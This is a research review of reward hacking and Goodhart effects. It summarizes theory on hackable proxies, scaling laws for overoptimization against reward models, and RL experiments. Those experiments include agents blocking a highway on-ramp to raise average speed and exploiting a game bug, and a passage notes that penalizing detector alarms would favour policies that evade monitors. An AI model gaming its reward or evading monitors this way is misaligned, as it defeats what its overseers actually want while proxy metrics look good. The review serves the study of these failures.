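Two open-source reward models, both small by current standards, were also tested for heavy tails. Scores for text generated by a language model looked roughly normal. Scores for random text were ambiguous for one model. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but using the best of them 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered only a minute share of possible strings.

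A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper, objected to the word "catastrophic". The theorem describes true value returning to its starting point, and the commenter argued that being no better off than before is not very bad. The reply was that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while it learns a new one. The commenter is right about what the theorem proves. True value eventually falls and all the gain is lost, but the harm is not unlimited.

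How bad that is depends on the starting average. The paper adds that for a superintelligent system, the starting policy might put the world into an irreversible random state. That would be a catastrophe, but the starting policy would have caused it, not the selection.

### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these results. Another commenter on the post gave the familiar example of smiles, which no longer indicate happiness in a world where lifeless copies of people far outnumber people. In that world the error is large because the world is bad, which is the extremal effect again. The authors conceded that this effect is probably more important overall than the one they modelled.

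Dropping independence can remove the benefits of light tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with a variance of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every option whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and has normal noise with a variance of 4 for those inside it. If the noise applied to every option, selection would raise expected true value without limit. Making the proxy more accurate about excellent options prevents this, because only mediocre ones can now get a lucky overestimate, and such luck is much more common than excellence. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since a mediocre option near the top of its range needs less luck to reach a high score.)

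El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting harder on the proxy lowers expected true value without limit. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so the proxy appears equally reliable for good and bad options. But the error has a heavier tail for worse options, so the highest scores come increasingly from terrible ones. This supports the third of the four claims, but only for a distribution designed to produce this result.

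El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender. Users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across the candidate algorithms, proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the candidate with the best proxy score can be far from the best even when the proxy correlates well with true satisfaction.

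### One turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, it won't recover with even stronger selection. The main condition for this result is that stronger selection shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores.

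They state the theorem for every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives an expected true reward of

$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n.$$

This is 0.40 for one sample and 0.61 for three. It falls to about 0.05 at 45 samples, then climbs to 0.63 at 1,000 and 0.99 at 5,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

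When that condition holds, a designer who sees true reward fall after an earlier rise can stop, because drawing more samples will never raise it again. Without the condition, the decline might be temporary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work on log-normal errors suggests a curve that rises, falls and rises again, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Finding out which shapes are common requires measuring curves on real language models.

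### Which proxies are safe from hacking?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any proxy can rule out such a decline. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* over a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner, so it is safe even though it is incomplete. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although those two together are worth more to the owner.

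The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic scores 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The same holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. This is because each of these sets contains a small region in which policies can vary in every direction, and unless one of the two exceptions applies, some of those changes raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

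For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a safe proxy under the original theorem that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition. If each policy is written as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state, these vectors must not all lie on a single line. The theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so the designer's proxy may still be unsafe.

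*Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement that a proxy be unhackable "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. An optimizer is unlikely to end up with a policy that has a low proxy score, so it hardly matters if the true reward ranks that policy highly. In the coin-toss example, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 to the owner.

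### When capability enlarges the set

If a more capable system can carry out every policy that a weaker one can, along with some new ones, any pair of policies that made the proxy hackable for the weaker system also makes it hackable for the stronger one. The new policies can add such pairs, so a proxy that was safe for the weaker system may be hackable for the stronger one.

A stronger system does not necessarily do worse under a hackable proxy. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, while the proxy counts clean rooms. A robot that can clean only one room a day cannot hack this proxy, because every room scores the same. A robot that can clean two might choose the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5, when the kitchen alone is worth 3. A robot that can clean all three does so, which gives the owner the full value of 5.5. The proxy is still hackable over the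 third robot's policies, but the policy that scores highest is also the best one.

The statistical results don't settle the question either, because they concern stricter selection from a fixed pool of options, and a more capable system draws from a different pool. Having more options should help if the new ones have the same light-tailed, independent errors as the old ones, but it may do harm if the new ones include outcomes that the proxy badly overrates.

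## How does true reward change as language models are optimized harder?

In theory, true reward may keep rising, level off or fall as optimization gets stronger. Measuring the curve with human judges would be expensive because every point needs many judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a gold reward model instead.

### A gold model and its proxies

Their gold reward model has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored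 the results with the gold model.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked its favourite from larger and larger sets of answers:

| Answers drawn | Proxy's favourite | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Drawing 100 answers instead of 10 raised the proxy score and replaced the right answer with a silly one. The gold score then recovered. The smooth curves below don't show such swings because they are averages over many prompts. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, which most people would call a mistake. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment captures the mismatch between the proxy and gold models, but not the further mismatch between the gold model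 and what people want.

The rise and fall also appears when performance is measured by correct answers instead of a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Under several reward models, accuracy improves as the number of samples grows and then declines.

### Where the curves turn

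Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero, so the gold score $R(d)$ is the gain from optimization. Two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

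The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the losses build up.

The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice that distance. (Here $\alpha/2\beta$ is the distance at which the score peaks, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so it peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and its gain returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$.

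| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance where the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

These curves support the claim that true reward eventually falls as optimization pressure rises, but not that it falls suddenly. Overshooting the best-of-n peak by 10% in distance reduces the gain by 1% from its peak value, and overshooting by 50% reduces it by 25%.

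A model with a maximum answer length can write only finitely many answers, so its average gold score cannot fall below the score of the worst one. When extrapolated, however, both formulas give a gold score that falls without limit, and Gao and colleagues describe the $\beta$ term as causing an unbounded loss in the limit.

For best-of-n, the researchers did test the formula beyond the data that suggested it. They chose it after looking at samples of up to $n = 1{,}000$ (5.9 nats), then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (10 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. However, sixty times as many samples took the policy only 30% further in $d$, from 2.4 to 3.2. If the gold score for some proxy peaked at 1,000 samples, the formula predicts that the gain would disappear completely at about 50 billion samples, which is too many to draw in practice.

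The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers chose it after trying several others on the data they already had, although it extrapolated well from low divergences to higher ones. Its slope is also infinite at $d = 0$, so they expect it to fail for very light training.

### Better proxies move the peak

A larger proxy can take more optimization before the gold score starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size and let only $\beta$ fall as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ can move the peak a lot because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at 7.4 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the peak score to 1.79.

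More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

Gao and colleagues think that most of the eventual fall in the gold score comes from proxies scoring answers unlike those they were trained on, since independent normal noise alone could not make it fall. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy may learn that length is good in itself, and a strongly optimized policy will then write answers far longer than anybody wants. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

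If unfamiliar answers are the problem, designers can collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and train a new proxy. Suppose they cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each time. Adding up the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k,$$

so retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a small language model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most of the methods they tried improved little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained however they arranged the retraining. The logarithm also implies diminishing returns, though the formula assumes that every round is equally effective and they didn't set out to test that.

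### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimization by varying its strength, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. A policy that reached 10 nats under a strong penalty scored no higher on the gold model than one that reached 10 nats without a penalty.

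Explicitly penalizing the policy's distance from its starting point raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

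*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) interprets the penalty as controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction, which fits these results. In a test on a model with 1 billion parameters, stronger penalties kept the policy closer to its starting point but reduced exploration.

A strong penalty can therefore also stop a policy before its true reward peaks. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a story-writing model under five penalty strengths, and the weakest gave the best stories according to their gold model. Neither experiment found the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved possible, in which the proxy score becomes very high while the policy barely changes. But neither tested for the extremely rare, extremely high-scoring outputs on which that argument depends.

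Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence because best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ in how they use it. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak true reward and to pass that peak. A limit of 6 nats that is sensible for best-of-n might stop reinforcement learning soon after it starts.

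The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. On this plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reaches a higher gold score than best-of-n.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now replace the reward model with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the starting policy. Because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, there is some reason to hope that it would avoid overoptimization.

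*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that summary quality rose and then fell as language models moved further from their starting points. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. They ran each method with seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured quality by how often OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the new summaries better than the human-written ones in the dataset. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best within the first quarter of the training data and got worse from then on.

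The paper shows how this can happen with a prompt that has three possible answers. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. These labels require only that A and B be equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B satisfies them, but so does a policy that always answers C. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training may shift probability towards answers that nobody has judged.

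Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The hump has now appeared under quite different training methods, but it is still unclear which of the two formulas is better.

### How far the data let a designer go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

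$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Their argument treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ independent answers then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average when $m$ is large, and two things limit $m$. Picking the best of $m$ answers uses roughly $\log m$ nats, so a budget of $K$ pays for a choice among about $e^K$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the designer knows nothing about the rest. If only a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, about $2pM$ of the known ones are usable. For any policy, therefore,

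$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this bound, and they prove a similar result for noisy comparisons.

The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A policy with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs for the gold model to compare. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score its chosen answers reached at any number of samples.

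For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the two larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin. The experiment is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula. If the formula is right, doubling the gain by collecting data alone means raising $M$ to its fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

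The practical advice is to set $K$ at about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information the designer has collected, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons and an invented $p$ of 1%, the budget is 8 nats, or best-of-n with about 8,000 samples. Ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many samples. Nobody has measured $p$, though, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized quantity, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

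The law also describes a ceiling on the gain in true reward. In the theory, the ideal proxy assigns each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers expected true reward, but the gain stops growing. The measured curves must therefore fall because the trained proxies are worse than the ideal one, and the law doesn't predict how steep that fall will be. The experiments also used no human judges and didn't train the policy, which stayed the same size throughout.

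### Does a larger policy overoptimize more?

To test the effect of capability rather than optimization pressure, Gao and colleagues optimized a second policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, against the same proxy. Contrary to their expectation, the larger policy did not overoptimize substantially faster. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

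In best-of-$n$, KL divergence depends only on $n$, so the larger model could draw about as many samples as the smaller one before the gold score began to fall. This is direct evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a more capable system always exploits its objective more when optimized equally hard.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may only be a better model of the human-written answers it trained on, so optimization would reweight those answers by the proxy's scores in much the same way whether the policy is large or small. That seems plausible when the proxy's mistakes are easy to exploit. For example, if the proxy overrates long answers, a small model can write them as well as a large one. Extra capability would matter if the overrated answers took skill to produce, as with a false proof convincing enough to fool a careful checker.

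Comparing two model sizes can rule out a large difference between them on that task, but it can't establish a trend or reveal a threshold above 6 billion parameters. The peak is also hard to locate exactly because the curve is so flat near the top. Gao and colleagues describe this part of their work as brief and ask for a more careful study. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

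The result has nonetheless influenced later research. Wolf and colleagues cite it as one reason for using a policy of only 410 million parameters.

Studies with more policy sizes have mixed results. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size. The larger policies gained less, as Gao and colleagues had found. With longer training, the proxy reward kept rising while performance on reasoning and other tests improved only marginally. The gap between proxy and true reward therefore widened, but true reward did not clearly fall.

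In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. It moved furthest from its starting point, began to overoptimize almost at once, and relied more on crude features such as length. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and, under one of the three methods, showed almost none. But in DPO and related methods the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy comes with a better proxy, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a better proxy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less reward hacking in larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, though the rate was still 11.9% in the best case.

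The clearest evidence that larger policies overoptimize sooner comes from Raychev and colleagues. They trained story-writing policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge model. One version of the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and another answered immediately. A 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes rated the stories.

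With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best gold ratings when the recorded training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy, the largest, peaked around step 130, but its peak was the highest. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the 4-billion policy rose, while its gold rating fell so far that the step-320 version would be expected to win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version.

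When the proxy was the judge that answered immediately, larger policies scored higher and wrote better stories, and the largest was still near its best score at the end. Under the other proxy, larger policies began to decline earlier.

Each of these curves comes from a single training run, and the gold model is open to doubt. It belongs to the same model family as the judges and also answers without reasoning, so it may share the preferences of the judge that appears to do better. When a different model compared the best stories produced under the two judges, it chose those from the immediate judge in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of the highly rated sets, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. The gold model compares stories two at a time, so its score does not reward variety across the set.

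The peaks are also measured in training steps, and Raychev and colleagues do not consider their KL records reliable enough to convert steps into KL distance. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have peaked early only because it had moved further from its starting point by step 130. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the larger policy had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of steps.

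## Do more capable reinforcement learning agents exploit faulty rewards more?

Comparisons between language models of different sizes are hard to interpret, partly because the gold model is only a stand-in for the true reward. Simulated drivers, game players and robots allow a cleaner test, because researchers write the true reward themselves and can make the agent more capable without changing its proxy reward.

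Pan and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind in 2022. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulations and varied how capable the agents were. As the agents' neural networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

### Four simulations and nine proxies

In the traffic simulation, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car ahead. The agent controls the remaining cars. It receives the position and speed of its cars and their immediate neighbours, and sets the acceleration of each car it controls. One road layout has an on-ramp joining a highway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

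In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets social-distancing rules for a city modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The glucose agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and gets a noisy reading of the patient's blood sugar every five minutes. The last agent plays the Atari game Riverraid, where it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies, and it sees only the pixels on the screen.

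| Simulation | What the true reward counts | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Commute time and acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Commute time and acceleration | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Commute time and acceleration | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
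| Traffic | Commute time and acceleration | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health, economic and political costs | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Health, economic and political costs | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
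| Glucose | Cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm as networks grew, compared with four of the five that measure the wrong quantity or cover too small an area. This fits the earlier finding that even a small positive weight can protect an attribute. But with only nine cases, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in six if the kind of error made no difference.

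For the results in the table, Pan and colleagues varied model size by changing the width and depth of the networks. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. They also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, but each in only one simulation.

### The highway merge

The best-known result comes from the on-ramp task, which rewards average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, where other drivers slow down slightly to make room, and everyone gets through.

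Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway drivers then have no reason to slow down, and because there are far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, the average speed of all the cars goes up. The passengers on the ramp never arrive, so the average commute becomes much longer.

Suppose there are 20 cars on a kilometre of highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds to cover the kilometre. If the ramp cars stop, the highway cars travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Stopping the ramp cars raises the average speed of all 22 from 20 to 22.7 metres per second. But after ten minutes, their average time spent on the journey is 91 seconds, and it keeps growing until the ramp cars move.

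More generally, let there be $H$ cars on the highway and $R$ on the ramp. Write $v_m$ for everyone's speed when the ramp cars merge and $v_b$ for the speed of the highway cars when the ramp cars stop. Stopping raises the average speed if

$$\frac{v_b}{v_m} > 1 + \frac{R}{H}.$$

Blocking the ramp raises the average speed only if the highway cars speed up by more than 10% when 2 cars are stuck on the ramp, or by more than 50% when 10 are. The proxy is therefore most dangerous when only a few people get stuck, which is also when someone looking at averages is least likely to notice them. A designer who monitored only average speed would conclude that the larger networks were better drivers.

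### When the more capable agent may have been right

The pandemic proxy that ignores political cost still counts infections and the severity of restrictions. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with small networks, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The larger agents therefore did well on health and the economy. They scored worse on the true reward because it also penalizes political cost, since restrictions imposed before clear signs of infection may cause unrest.

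Many public-health officials would call early action good policy. Whether the larger agents did damage here depends entirely on how much weight the true reward gives to political cost. That weight is a value judgement and cannot be derived from the simulation.

The glucose result depends on a similar judgement. The proxy is a standard medical measure of the risk that blood sugar becomes dangerous. The true reward is based on what the treatment costs a patient who cannot easily afford it. Agents with larger networks lowered the risk further but gave more insulin to do so. Pan and colleagues put the price of insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. By their calculation, the larger agents' treatment cost more overall. Their patients were still safer, and many patients would gladly pay the difference.

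If we set these two cases aside as disputable, the three remaining falls in true reward all come from the traffic simulator. In those three, cars stay stuck on a ramp indefinitely, which is much harder to defend as a good outcome.

In Riverraid, more capable agents earned a higher true reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. The game gives points for destroying enemies, so agents lost points by holding their fire. But agents with larger networks steered better and survived much longer, which raised their proxy reward and also let them pass enough checkpoints to more than make up for the lost points.

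Some agents in the same experiment exploited a simulator bug that can stop the plane at the start of a level while time keeps running. A stationary plane doesn't crash or need to shoot, so the pacifist reward keeps accumulating. The trend with model size was still favourable, which shows that a proxy can be exploitable without larger agents doing worse under it.

### Training time, precision and observation

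The other Riverraid proxy gives too little weight to smooth movement. True reward did not fall under this proxy as networks grew, but it did when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer. The true and proxy rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

This makes it harder to sort proxies into safe and unsafe ones. A "no" in the table means only that true reward didn't fall across the network sizes tested. The two results also need not conflict, because longer training raises optimization pressure, while using a larger network for the same training time may not.

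Pan and colleagues varied the precision of actions by rounding the acceleration of the agent's cars to the nearest multiple of some step, then making the step smaller. As control became finer, true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same. To improve the agent's observations, they raised the rate of random testing in the pandemic simulation, which gives the agent more accurate information about how many people are infected. Again the proxy reward barely changed, and true reward fell slightly.

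These two results support the general worry less clearly than they first appear to. The agents lost true value but gained almost no proxy score, whereas in the usual account a more capable agent sacrifices true value for a higher proxy score. Perhaps many policies score about equally well on the proxy, and which one training produces doesn't depend on anything the proxy leaves out. Such a difference in true value could also be partly due to luck in training, especially in the pandemic case, where it was small.

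### A good correlation is no guarantee

Pan and colleagues checked whether the agents did harm only because the proxies were obviously bad. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of each agent they examined, both for agents less than 1% of the way through training and for the versions with the highest proxy reward.

The correlation between proxy and true reward was generally positive, and it was lower after training but still high. Agents could therefore do harm even when the proxy correlated well with the true reward across runs. The correlation describes variation among the runs of one agent, so it can be high for both a small agent and a larger one even if every run of the larger agent earns less true reward than every run of the smaller one.

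The highway merge was the exception, with a negative correlation. But *Correlated Proxies* later found a clear positive correlation between speed and short commutes in the same simulation when the agent's cars drove as people do. Fast traffic usually means short journeys on ordinary roads, where drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. A designer who checked average speed against records of human driving would therefore have had good reason to choose it as a proxy.

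### Detecting a bad policy from its behaviour

Since designers often cannot see the true reward, Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could recognize a harmful policy from its behaviour. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains policies of different sizes from the traffic and pandemic simulations. One author labelled the policies acceptable or problematic according to their true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones. The detector has no access to the true reward. It is given one trusted policy with a small or medium-sized network, whose performance is acceptable but not optimal, and must identify which of the other policies are problematic.

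At each step of a run, the baseline detectors measure how far the unknown policy's action probabilities are from the trusted policy's. They then take either the average or the range of these distances over the run, and flag the policy if the result is large.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Different detectors did best on different tasks, so a designer choosing one in advance might pick one that was close to useless for their task.

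Detectors of this kind measure how unusual a policy is rather than how bad it is, so they can flag a policy that drives much better than the trusted one. They can also miss a harmful policy, as *Correlated Proxies* shows with the glucose simulation. A policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than a sensible one can look almost identical from one moment to the next, but the small shortfalls add up and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A monitor that tracked blood sugar instead of doses would be much more likely to detect the problem.

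The benchmark is also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because its policies were trained without reference to the detectors. If designers penalized an agent whenever a detector raised an alarm, training would favour policies that avoid the alarm, including harmful ones.

### How much does the experiment establish?

On the four claims, the experiment gives good evidence that true value can fall as capability rises, and some evidence that it can fall suddenly. It can't show that true value falls without limit. It also doesn't show how often any of this happens, because Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies themselves. The figure of five out of nine depends on that choice, and another team might have chosen proxies that failed every time or never. The four traffic proxies also share one simulator, so they aren't four independent tests.

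The claim that the drops are sudden has the weakest support, because too few network sizes lie near each drop to tell a steep decline from an abrupt one. The best reason to call the drops transitions is that behaviour changes with them. Cars stop on the ramp instead of merging, and it is hard to see stopping as a slightly stronger version of merging.

It is also unclear what the larger networks contributed. Stopping a car is simple, so a small network could presumably represent a policy that does it. If so, the small agents merged because their training didn't lead them to the better-scoring policy, and different training might have. Model size would then affect what an agent learns in a given amount of training, and the drop might come at a different size with another training method.

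The agents in the 2022 experiments were small networks that learned a single task from scratch. They had no information about roads or epidemics beyond what was in their simulator, and none about what their designers wanted. Current general-purpose systems have a great deal of both kinds of information, which could make them better at finding faults in a reward or more likely to recognize that a strategy is unwanted. The 2022 results don't show which effect is larger.

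### Later runs of the same simulations

Later researchers have reused these simulations mainly to test remedies, and in the process they have confirmed that the faulty rewards do harm. *Correlated Proxies* trained agents in three of the four, five times each with different random seeds, and added a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

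| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

The base policy is a plausible ordinary one, such as a model of human driving in the traffic simulation. Agents trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy in every case, and in traffic their true reward was about 25 times as negative. As a control, the last column shows agents trained on the true reward. They beat the base policy in all four simulations, so the damage came from the faulty reward and not from tasks too difficult for agents of this kind to learn.

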